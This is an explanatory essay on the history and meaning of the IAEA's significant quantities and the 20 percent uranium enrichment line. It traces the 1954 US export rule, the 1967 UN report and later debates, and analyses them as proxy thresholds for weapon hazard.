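# The IAEA's significant quantities and the 20 percent enrichment line as measures of weapon hazard

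## Enriched uranium, plutonium and the IAEA's table of quantities

The Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons. It measures this material in significant quantities (SQs). One SQ is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, the rarer and more useful kind of uranium, contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235.

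Inspectors plan their work around the IAEA's significant quantities and the 20 percent enrichment line. Governments and newspapers use these figures more loosely, to say how close a country is to a bomb. Officials chose these round numbers as proxies for a harder judgment about when someone could make a nuclear explosive, and critics have argued since 1994 that the significant quantities are too high.

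### Isotopes, enrichment and plutonium

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but uranium has several isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, but their nuclei behave differently. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and fresh neutrons that can split further nuclei. This splitting is called fission, and physicists call a material fissile if slow neutrons can cause it, as they can in uranium-235 but not in uranium-238. The chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons reach other fissile nuclei before they escape or something else absorbs them. In a small piece of material, too many escape. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the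 reaction sustains itself. It varies with the material's composition and circumstances, so neither uranium nor plutonium has a single critical mass that a rule could adopt.

Enrichment means the share of uranium-235 in a batch of uranium, and also the industrial process of raising that share. The process is hard and costly because uranium's isotopes are so alike. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes it in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) as the main barrier to making uranium fit for weapons. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 percent or more.

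Plutonium occurs naturally only in traces, but it builds up in any reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically. In that respect separation is easier than enrichment, although the intense radioactivity of spent fuel requires heavy shielding. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, name highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium as the most common of the materials that every type of nuclear explosive needs. A third, uranium-233, is produced by irradiating the metal thorium.

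### A slope in nature, a line in the rules

Uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235, so at lower enrichment fewer neutrons go on to cause another fission and an explosive would need more uranium. The amount needed rises continuously as enrichment falls, with no abrupt change at 20 percent.

The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that diluting HEU down to ordinary reactor fuel effectively removes the risk that terrorists who stole it could make a weapon from it. There are decent reasons to have two legal classes of uranium, which requires a line somewhere between that fuel and weapons-grade metal. People chose 20 percent in a series of decisions that goes back to a 1954 memorandum, and they could have chosen another figure, because physics does not determine where the line should fall. The same group holds that uranium just under the line is also usable in a weapon, in larger quantities, though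 others dispute this.

For some purposes the IAEA uses an accounting unit, the "effective kilogram", that has no step at 20 percent, unlike the SQ, which changes abruptly there. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, with the enrichment written as a fraction. A hundred kilograms at 19 percent come to 3.61 effective kilograms, and a hundred kilograms at 21 percent to 4.41. A site that customarily handles more than one effective kilogram counts as a nuclear facility, with the reporting duties that follow.

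### The agency, the treaty and safeguards

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its statute directs it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. It had 180 member states at the end of 2024.

The IAEA now does most of its inspection work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Department of Energy, 2021) lists five: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but keeps its right to civil nuclear energy.

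The IAEA checks that promise through safeguards, which consist of accounting, inspection and monitoring. Inspectors look first for diversion. Under the comprehensive agreements that most states have signed, a state diverts material if it removes it from peaceful use for a weapon or "for purposes unknown". The agency can therefore find diversion when declared material is gone and nobody can account for it, even if it finds no bomb programme. Safeguards also aim to detect material and activities that a state never declared, for which there may be no records to check.

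*IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, gives the IAEA's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. For 2024, the IAEA reported that it could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For 92 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

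The IAEA uses its significant quantities to monitor governments, not to guard against theft. Each state is responsible for protecting its nuclear material from thieves and terrorists, and the IAEA has no legal authority over how it does so.

### The table

The quantities appear in a dictionary of inspection terms, the *Safeguards Glossary*, whose current edition the IAEA (2022) published in October of that year. These are all of them:

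| Material | Class | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| HEU (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
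| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA treats material as direct-use if it can be used in an explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (turning one element or isotope into another in a reactor). This includes plutonium in spent fuel, although it would take more time and effort to use than separated plutonium. Indirect-use material needs one of those steps first. It includes low-enriched uranium (LEU), natural uranium, depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and thorium.

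In the right-hand column, the IAEA measures plutonium and enriched uranium differently. For plutonium, it counts the total weight of the element, whatever its mix of isotopes, so plutonium made for weapons and plutonium from a power station count alike. For enriched uranium, it counts only the weight of the uranium-235. One SQ of HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment or 125 kg at 20 percent. An explosive needs more uranium at lower enrichment, but the SQ reflects only part of that increase, because the amount of uranium-235 needed also rises as enrichment falls, while the SQ stays at 25 kg of uranium-235 from 20 percent enrichment to 100 percent.

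The table gives figures for natural and depleted uranium for convenience, and they are clearly rounded. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg listed for low-enriched uranium.

The table excludes plutonium that consists mostly of plutonium-238, an isotope used mainly as a heat source, for example in spacecraft. A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium from safeguards if more than 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, but the exemption is not automatic.

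*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reproduces the table with a misprint. Its two enriched-uranium rows list uranium-233, where the IAEA's original correctly lists uranium-235. In the foreword to the glossary that contains the original table, the IAEA states that the glossary has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over what a safeguards agreement means. The quantities are thus working figures, but the IAEA still uses them. In its report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) stated its deadline for detecting missing HEU in terms of one SQ.

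### Reading the definition

The glossary defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a ...".

The quantities are "approximate", and nobody at the IAEA supposes that 7.9 kg of plutonium differs in kind from 8.1 kg. "Cannot be excluded" means that the agency, with the information it has, cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb from 8 kg. It does not mean that a given state could do so, or that it would need that much.

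SQs allow for the material that a maker would unavoidably lose in converting and shaping it, so an SQ is larger than the amount that would end up inside a finished device. The IAEA warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, which is a physical quantity that an experimenter can determine for a given material in a given arrangement. An SQ is an administrative quantity, based on both physics and assumptions about manufacturing, that gives inspectors a target.

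One mistake that follows from overlooking this wording is to call the SQ the minimum amount needed for a bomb. George Moore, writing for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, objects to that reading and to the milder, more common one that an SQ is roughly the amount that goes into one weapon. The milder reading is closer to the text and does limited harm as shorthand, but it still turns a statement about what the agency cannot rule out into a statement about what a weapon needs. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the two make different assumptions about the adversary. This difference strongly suggests that neither figure is a physical minimum.

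Safeguards apply to a state's nuclear material well below one SQ, and it is also a mistake to assume that any smaller amount is safe or of no concern to others. States can request exemptions for small holdings, but only within set limits. The IAEA also plans for small losses, and uses the term "protracted diversion" for the removal of material in fractions that add up to an SQ over an accounting period. It may treat a single removal of less than one SQ as abrupt diversion if it makes up a large part of what the site declared.

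### Converting a stock

Suppose a country runs a few power reactors and one old research reactor, and declares the holdings in the first column below. To convert each holding into significant quantities, an accountant finds the weight of the element or isotope specified in the IAEA's table and divides it by the matching quantity.

| Holding | Weight that counts | Divided by | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
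| 400 kg of plutonium in spent fuel | 400 kg of plutonium | 8 kg | 50 |
| 60 kg of HEU at 90 percent | 54 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg | 2.16 |
| 30 tonnes of LEU at 4 percent | 1,200 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg | 16 |
| 150 tonnes of natural uranium | 150 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 15 |
| 50 tonnes of depleted uranium | 50 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 2.5 |

The total is 85.66 SQs, or about 86. People get the second column wrong. Dividing the full 30 tonnes of LEU by 75 kg, for example, would give 400 SQs instead of 16.

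The total of 86 SQs overstates the number of bombs within this country's reach. About 52 of the SQs are direct-use material, but 50 of those are plutonium that nobody has yet separated from spent fuel. The remaining 33.5 would need enrichment or irradiation in a reactor before they could be used in an explosive. The 2.16 SQs of HEU are a small part of the total, but they are probably what an inspector would worry about most. The IAEA deals with these differences by checking some materials more often than others.

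Japan declared 8.6 tonnes of civil plutonium on its own territory at the end of 2024, or 1,075 SQs at 8 kg each. This figure appears in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2026), a group of independent experts. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 gives a worldwide total of 240,530 SQs under safeguards, about a quarter more than the roughly 193,500 in a fact sheet from nine years earlier (IAEA, 2015).

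### Proxy thresholds

The SQ and the 20 percent line are both proxy thresholds, which are limits on something measurable that stand in for a judgment about harm. The alcohol limit for drivers is another example. Legislators care about crashes, but a police officer at the roadside cannot measure the chance of a crash, so the officer measures breath alcohol instead. Whoever sets such a limit has to decide, even if only implicitly, which harm it is about, whose abilities it assumes, how much margin to leave and what is practical to measure.

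The harm considered in the SQ is the making of one nuclear explosive device, whatever the size of the explosion. The SQ does not apply to "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives and may use substances that are not in the table.

Each threshold is based on assumptions about the skill and resources of a state or group, which can be called its reference actor. The IAEA's reference actor is a government, and the agency does not assume that this government is backward. Between 1988 and 1995, the agency drew up standard rules for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of site, on the premise that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever was known about that state. The American figure of 4 kg differs from the IAEA's 8 kg because the two are based on different reference actors.

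The allowance for manufacturing losses makes the SQ larger, so more material can go missing before the loss reaches the amount inspectors must be able to detect. This is unusual, because in most safety rules a margin makes the limit stricter, as when an engineer rates a bridge for less than it can bear. An actor who wasted less than the IAEA assumes would need less material than the amount in the table. The phrase "cannot be excluded" suggests caution, but the glossary contains no breakdown of how much of the 8 kg or the 25 kg is allowance for losses and how much is added caution.

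Material is a good choice for measurement because inspectors can weigh plutonium, test samples of uranium and compare the results with a plant's books. The Union of Concerned Scientists also calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Intention and skill are harder to measure. The IAEA leaves a state's intentions out of its analysis of how the state might acquire material for a weapon, and the SQ accounts for skill only through the assumptions used to set it. If engineers learn to build a weapon with less material, inspectors' measurements will not show it, and the SQ will stay the same until somebody decides to change it. The values in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

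## 1954 to 1980: the 20 percent line, from export rule to international standard

American officials set the 20 percent line in 1954, three years before the IAEA was founded. They had to decide what uranium they could export as reactor fuel without also supplying material for a bomb.

Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20 percent line back to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency for peaceful use. This reversed the Truman administration's policy of keeping the American monopoly in atomic weapons for as long as possible. Brown and Glaser list several motives for the programme. Eisenhower wanted to calm public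 fear of the atom at home and to present a less warlike America abroad. He also believed that the United States could spare the uranium more easily than the Soviet Union could, so matching gifts might slow Soviet weapon-building. American industry stood to gain as well, since a country that bought an American research reactor might later buy a power station. Soviet officials objected that spreading reactors would increase the material available for weapons, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov made this point to the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in Geneva in May 1954.

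The United States went ahead in August 1954, when the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, issued directive NSC 5431. It recommended helping other countries to build research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes rather than electricity, and supplying the fuel for them. The fuel had to be "of less than weapons grade", a phrase nobody had defined. Officials understood that the uranium enriched to 93 percent commonly used in American research reactors could not go abroad, but the directive gave no guidance on enrichment levels between that and natural uranium.

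### Hafstad's two-part rule

Lawrence Hafstad had to define the phrase. He was director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the weapons programme and civil reactor work in the United States. In the Commission's secret draft report, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954), he wrote that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapon quality.

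Hafstad began with the strictest possible definition, under which fuel would qualify only if nobody could ever start a nuclear explosion with it. But every reactor needs a critical mass to work, so any reactor might conceivably run out of control and act as a very poor weapon. No fuel would meet that definition, so he looked for a looser one. He cited an estimate that uranium enriched to less than about 5 percent could not sustain a nuclear explosion in any amount. He also cited information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, that uranium at 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon", and concluded that 10 percent was "safe in any quantity".

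The 5 percent figure was an estimate of a physical limit, but the 10 percent figure depended on what weapon designers in 1954 considered practical. Hafstad added that "no definite upper limit can be set", apparently meaning that Los Alamos could not say at what enrichment uranium became usable in a weapon.

For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, Hafstad relied on limiting quantity, since a country with too little material could not assemble a weapon at any enrichment. He proposed that the commission cap the total any one country could hold. The cap tightened as enrichment rose, reaching about 31 kg of uranium at 20 percent. To calculate it, he defined a weapon as an explosive with a yield of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. This was a cautious choice. Brown and Glaser note that the first nuclear weapons had yields of 15 to 20 kilotons and that fission weapons had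 reached 500 by 1952, although even one kiloton is far beyond the largest conventional bombs.

The cap allowed a country as much uranium as might, by Hafstad's own estimate, be just enough for one weapon, so the quantity itself included no safety margin. Brown and Glaser summarize his principle as giving no foreign country enough for a single one-kiloton device, which makes the cap sound slightly stricter than it was. Hafstad acknowledged that the amount might be enough, but replied that making a weapon from such material "would require the utmost ingenuity". He was relying on recipients to lack that ingenuity. His reference actor was therefore a country without an expert weapons laboratory, though he never described such a country or gave evidence about how long it would remain without one.

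He went up to 20 percent to accommodate the reactors. If 10 percent was safe in any quantity, a limit set there would have needed no cap. His report compares several American research reactors running on highly enriched fuel with versions redesigned for 20 percent. The last column below converts the fuel in three of them to total uranium, the quantity the cap limited.

| Reactor | Uranium-235 in the core at 93 percent | Uranium-235 in the core at 20 percent | Total uranium at 20 percent |
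|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor, Idaho | 4.6 kg | 5.75 kg | about 29 kg |
| Bulk Shielding Facility, a "swimming pool" reactor | 2.4 kg | 3.0 kg | 15 kg |
| CP-5, a heavy-water reactor | 1.15 kg | 1.4 kg | 7 kg |

A reactor designed for 20 percent enrichment instead of 93 needed only 20 or 25 percent more uranium-235 and modestly more power. Below 20 percent, the uranium-235 requirement rose sharply in most designs. At 10 percent it might be two or three times the requirement at 93, which would make the reactor considerably more expensive. The 10 in the rule thus came from weapon designers and the 20 from reactor engineers. Hafstad did not explain why he chose 20 percent rather than a higher figure such as 25, at which the reactors would presumably have performed slightly better.

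His recommendations distinguished uranium enriched up to 10 percent, which was not of "weapons quality" in any amount, from uranium between 10 and 20 percent, which was not of "weapons significance" as long as the country stayed under its cap. He asked the commission to accept both as meeting the council's directive. But the summary at the front of his report said only that uranium at 20 percent or less was "not of weapons quality", omitting both the cap and the distinction at 10 percent.

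The IAEA's present categories do not quite agree with this analysis, as Brown and Glaser point out. The agency counts all uranium below 20 percent as indirect-use material, whereas Hafstad thought that sufficiently skilled people might be able to use uranium near 20 percent without enriching it further. Hafstad's cap at 20 percent was also much smaller, containing about 6 kg of uranium-235, compared with 75 kg in one SQ of uranium just below 20 percent.

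### The end of the cap

Hafstad expected small programmes. He asked for an initial allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235, which he thought would start anything from three to perhaps fifty facilities. The range was wide because he expected some customers to want tiny reactors and others to want assemblies for experiments at almost no power, which could each take about 30 kg of uranium-235 at an enrichment of only 1 or 2 percent. He thought most of the material could be supplied at 10 percent enrichment or less if necessary, where the cap would not apply. By December 1954 the United States had announced that it was setting aside 100 kg of nuclear material for the proposed international agency's programmes, according to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954).

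Hafstad's cap seems to appear in an early agreement, under which the United States agreed in July 1955 to lease reactor fuel to Israel. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), limits Israel's holding to 6 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, or 30 kg of uranium if all of it was at 20 percent. The agreement gives no reason for the limit, but 30 kg is so close to Hafstad's 31 kg that a connection seems likely. However, the commission could supply extra fuel to keep the reactor running while used elements cooled in Israel or new ones were on their way, so the total in the country could rise above 6 kg of uranium-235 whenever the commission thought it necessary.

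Buyers elsewhere soon wanted more than a small reactor with a single load of fuel. American firms sold several reactors modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor, including one to Brazil, one to Denmark and two to West Germany. Brown and Glaser estimated that a typical core held 20 to 30 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. A single reactor could use up nearly all of its country's allowance, even without counting the next load of fuel or the spent fuel in storage, and countries such as Germany and Japan were building more than one facility. According to Hafstad's own figures, the Materials Testing Reactor, redesigned for 20 percent fuel, would have held about 29 kg of uranium and had a nominal fuel cycle of 32 days.

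The enrichment limit was also in difficulty, because fuel at 20 percent has to contain more than four times as much uranium as fuel at 93 percent to hold the same weight of uranium-235, and designers wanted to fit it into the same space. Hafstad had admitted that no reactor in the United States ran on uranium between 10 and 20 percent, and that the most promising fuel material had gone through only limited tests. In August 1955 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told an international conference in Geneva that American reactors had tested sample elements at 20 percent, of the type intended for foreign buyers. These elements were still difficult to make reliably.

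By 1957 the commission was allowing limited exports of more highly enriched uranium for materials testing reactors. In March 1958 it authorised exports at up to 90 percent for research reactors as well. The reasons are in a progress report that the council's executive secretary circulated that year in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Richer fuel would make foreign reactors more efficient and economical, and American manufacturers had "experienced considerable difficulty in fabricating sound 20 per cent elements".

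Brown and Glaser write that the United States abandoned the 20 percent principle "altogether" in 1958, which is nearly right. Two conditions remained, that no core could contain more than 8 kg of uranium-235 (the match with the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium appears to be a coincidence) and that the receiving country had to accept comprehensive safeguards. The commission no longer limited each country's supply based on what a weapon needed. It now set the limit for each core based on what a reactor needed, and the United States relied on inspection instead of scarcity. Hafstad's sliding cap would have left a country with too little weapon-grade uranium to run any research reactor in the megawatt range.

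The trade grew quickly after that. By the middle of 1959, seventeen American-made research reactors were running overseas and sixteen more were under construction, according to Lay's 1960 memorandum to the council. The United States had distributed 286 kg of uranium-235 abroad for peaceful purposes, nearly three times Hafstad's initial allocation, and countries were amending their agreements to get larger amounts at higher enrichment. HEU became the standard fuel for the reactors America supplied, and most operators who had started with LEU switched to it. HEU exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967. Brown and Glaser put the total by 1978 at almost 18 tonnes, which would be about 650 of the IAEA's present significant quantities if it were all enriched to 90 percent.

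Commercial pressure contributed to the cap's failure, but the cap was also harder to maintain than the enrichment limit. An exporter can check a shipment's enrichment once, before it leaves the factory, and the enrichment stays the same until the fuel goes into a reactor. To enforce a national cap, the exporter has to add up everything a country already holds, including spent fuel and perhaps deliveries from other suppliers, and then turn away a customer whose latest order is no more dangerous in itself than the one before. Both parts of Hafstad's rule lapsed in 1958, and only the enrichment limit came back.

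### The return to 20 percent

India's nuclear test in 1974 made the trade in civil nuclear material look more dangerous, and by the late 1970s American policy had turned against exporting HEU. In 1978 the United States set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme to develop new LEU fuels, so that civil research reactors could stop using HEU. Its engineers tried to pack more uranium into the same volume of fuel, a problem manufacturers had failed to solve twenty years earlier.

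The programme took 20 percent as its target, although American officials had preferred a 10 percent line as recently as 1977. Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered returning to a limit on how much uranium enriched below 20 percent a country could have. Later HEU clean-out efforts, however, adopted a weight threshold, under which a country counts as cleared once it has less than one kilogram of HEU.

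The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a study led by the IAEA in which more than sixty countries took part, considered how civil nuclear energy might help states obtain weapons. In 1980 one of its working groups endorsed the 20 percent line in its findings on research reactors, which the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* quoted about twenty years later. More than 150 research reactors of significant power were running on HEU, in over 35 countries. The group recommended reducing their enrichment "preferably to 20% or less", and described that level as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability" of uranium-235.

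Hafstad had claimed less. He applied "safe in any quantity" to uranium at 10 percent. At 20 percent he relied on the cap and on the recipients' lack of ingenuity, and he conceded that both together might still allow one weapon. By 1980 the cap and the reservation about ingenuity were gone. "Isotopic barrier" also suggests that enough uranium-238 makes a weapon physically impossible, but there is no such physical threshold at 20 percent. The passage offers no new calculation to support the stronger wording. It cites only governments' recognition of the line, which doesn't require any of them to have tested it. The phrase "isotopic barrier" has reappeared in today's dispute over reactor fuel enriched to just below 20 percent.

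The working group was comparing 20 percent fuel with the 90 percent fuel that most of these reactors used, and by that comparison its recommendation was plainly sound. Its members treated risk above 20 percent as a matter of degree and considered the question settled only below that line. For reactors that could not yet reach 20 percent, they suggested 45 percent as a standard intermediate step, and they wrote that moving from the 90 percent range "as far as reasonable toward 20%" would be worthwhile.

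They were also concerned with reactor performance, as Hafstad had been. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) reprints the criteria they agreed on. Conversion should not make a reactor less safe or its fuel less reliable, and should cause no more than a "marginal" loss of performance or increase in operating cost. Nobody defined "marginal". *Nuclear Engineering International* found interpretations ranging from zero to 20 percent or more, with many operators accepting a loss of about 15 percent. The FRG-1, one of the reactors that the United States had supplied to West Germany in 1958, converted to LEU in 1991. The magazine estimated that the lost performance cost $2.1 million a year and complained that operators who had not converted paid nothing.

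That experience gives a rough check on the reactor half of the 1954 argument. Hafstad's report estimated that the Materials Testing Reactor would lose about 14 percent of its neutron flux, the stream of neutrons that makes such a reactor useful, if it moved to 20 percent fuel at the same power. Operators who made the change decades later, in other reactors and with other fuels, reported losses of about 15 percent. The agreement may be partly luck, but his view that 20 percent would involve no "large sacrifice in cost or usefulness" held up well once engineers learned to make the fuel. There has been no comparable test of the weapon half of the argument, about what "the utmost ingenuity" could achieve.

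### Glaser's argument from plutonium

Hafstad's only reasons for stopping at 20 percent were cost and reactor performance. If the danger always falls as enrichment falls, a cautious exporter should prefer 15 percent to 20, and 10 to 15, and accept a worse reactor. Glaser (2005), in *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion: Why 20%?*, gave a weapons-related reason for stopping at 20. Alexander Glaser later traced the Hafstad memorandum with Brown.

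The argument is that lowering the enrichment of reactor fuel reduces one risk and raises another. Less enriched fuel is less useful for a weapon when it arrives, but it contains more uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. The amount is four kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and nineteen at 5 percent. Plutonium forms from uranium-238 in the reactor, so less enriched fuel produces more plutonium. The sum of the two risks should be smallest somewhere between natural and weapon-grade uranium.

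Glaser calculated, for fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade, how much fresh uranium the reactor would need and how much plutonium would build up in the fuel. He then assessed what he called the net strategic value of all this material, meaning its overall worth to someone who wanted a weapon. The journal version of the work, *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (2006), has the same result, that the analysis "confirms the usefulness of the current enrichment limit". He was arguing chiefly against people who wanted to let new research reactors use fuel enriched to between 20 and 50 percent.

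Hafstad's own table shows the Materials Testing Reactor producing less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day with 93 percent fuel and 0.6 grams, more than thirty times as much, with 20 percent fuel. He did not mention plutonium in his argument for the limit, perhaps because the amount seemed too small to matter. At 0.6 grams a day, even this large research reactor would need over 36 years of continuous operation to make one SQ. Plutonium becomes a larger part of the hazard at lower enrichments and in more powerful reactors.

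Glaser gave the 20 percent line a justification that it lacked in 1954. By Hafstad's account, the limit gave up some safety to meet the needs of reactor engineering. Glaser argued that going much lower could increase the overall risk, so even an exporter concerned only with preventing weapons might choose fuel near 20 percent.

The argument supports a range around 20 percent better than it supports the exact figure. The sum of two smooth risks, one rising with enrichment and the other falling, changes very little near its minimum, so 17 or 22 percent would probably do about as well as 20. The position of the minimum also depends on how many kilograms of uranium at a given enrichment are considered as worrying as one kilogram of plutonium in spent fuel, which is a judgment about the adversary. The uranium would be more useful to a country that has an enrichment plant but cannot separate plutonium,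 and the spent fuel would be more useful to a country with the opposite capabilities. Glaser's calculation can therefore only partly inform the choice of how to equate the two materials.

Glaser's argument applies to fuel that is going into a research reactor. Uranium in a storeroom or at an enrichment plant makes no appreciable plutonium, so there is no plutonium risk to weigh against the risk from the uranium itself, and lower enrichment is simply safer. The IAEA draws its line at 20 percent for that uranium too. The justification for such stocks is still roughly the one Hafstad gave, without the cap on quantity he thought it needed. Glaser partly returned to the 1954 approach by counting how much uranium a reactor would use as well as how enriched it was, although the limit he was defending is based only on enrichment.

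## 1967 to 1980: how 8 kg and 25 kg became the IAEA's figures

Unlike the 20 percent line, the quantities in the IAEA's table go back to a United Nations report of October 1967 on the effects and costs of nuclear weapons. To estimate the cost of a nuclear force, the report allowed 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium for each warhead. The IAEA has cited the report as the source of its "threshold amounts", its term for roughly what a single nuclear explosive requires. Ten years after the report, the agency's advisers recommended the same figures as targets for inspectors.

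### The cost of a warhead

In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked Secretary-General U Thant for a report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy. Governments were still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some had not decided whether to build a bomb. Thant appointed twelve consultants from Canada, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations published their unanimous conclusions as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), document A/6858.

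The two quantities appear in Annex IV of the report, "Basic Costs of Nuclear Warheads", where the consultants estimated the cost of a weapons programme from the raw material to the missiles. For one warhead about as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, they allowed "some twenty-five kilogrammes" of weapons-grade uranium or "some eight kilogrammes" of plutonium. They left out uranium-233 because nobody was known to have used it in an explosive.

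The consultants credited both figures to a Swedish study prepared for the report, which they listed without an author or a title. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, but its defence research institute had studied them for years, and the institute's director, Martin Fehrm, was one of the twelve consultants. The figures may well reflect that work. The annex contains no calculation for either figure, and it notes that military secrecy severely limited what anyone could publish about assembling a warhead. Consultants from four nuclear-armed countries also signed the report. Some of them may have known how good the Swedish figures were, but they could hardly have used secret knowledge to correct the figures in public.

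The consultants estimated that the plutonium for 100 warheads, built over ten years, would cost $151 million. A "modest" force with those warheads, a few dozen bombers and fifty missiles would cost about $1,700 million. If each warhead had needed only half as much plutonium, the total would have fallen by less than 5 percent. The consultants concluded that only about six countries, besides the five that already had nuclear weapons, could afford such a force without diverting a major part of their technical resources from other work. An error of several kilograms in the plutonium estimate for each warhead would not have changed that conclusion.

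The same error matters much more to an inspector. Someone planning a first weapons programme who is unsure how much material a warhead needs should allow plenty, because running short would stop the work, but an inspector with the same doubt should assume that a little is enough. The Swedish estimate may not have been generous, but the consultants wanted to know what a new nuclear power would have to pay for, and nothing in the annex suggests that anyone looked for the smallest amount a capable state could manage with. The IAEA's phrase "cannot be excluded" comes closer to describing that smallest amount.

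### The Nagasaki explanation

The usual explanation of the 8 kg starts from the roughly 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb and treats the other 2 kg as an allowance for metal lost in manufacture. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that people commonly understand a significant quantity as the material for "one Nagasaki-like nuclear weapon", in a passage that Moore quotes in order to disagree with it. The IAEA separately states that the quantities take unavoidable losses into account, but neither it nor Lyman writes out the sum of 6 kg and 2 kg.

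The 1967 annex is consistent with that sum. The warhead the consultants priced was about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. They calculated the plutonium for a programme as 8 kg per warhead, or 80 kg for ten, and added nothing for waste. It seems more likely that the 8 kg already allowed for waste than that the consultants ignored it, since the annex is detailed enough to include $160,000 for administering a single underground test.

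However, the paragraph in the 1967 report that gives the 8 kg does not mention Nagasaki or losses, and the same reasoning does not work for uranium. Thomas Cochran, a physicist who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained far more than 25 kg of HEU. He takes the 25 kg to assume a kind of weapon that needs less uranium. The Swedish study therefore cannot have reached its uranium figure by taking the 1945 bomb and adding something for waste. It may still have reached its plutonium figure that way, but the Nagasaki explanation is only a plausible guess about one of the two numbers.

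### A term without a number

The phrase "significant quantities" entered safeguards separately from any figure. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, the IAEA needed a standard text for its agreements with each member, and it published one in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". Cochran points out that the document defines none of these key terms, so it doesn't specify how much material is significant or how soon detection must come to be timely.

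INFCIRC/153 sets exact limits on what a state may ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium, but paragraph 28 gives no figure for a significant quantity. Whatever the drafters' reason, this let the IAEA choose a figure itself and revise it later. Each state's agreement copies the paragraph, so changing a figure written into it would have meant amending each agreement. It also meant that states had promised to accept inspections aimed at significant quantities without agreeing how large those were.

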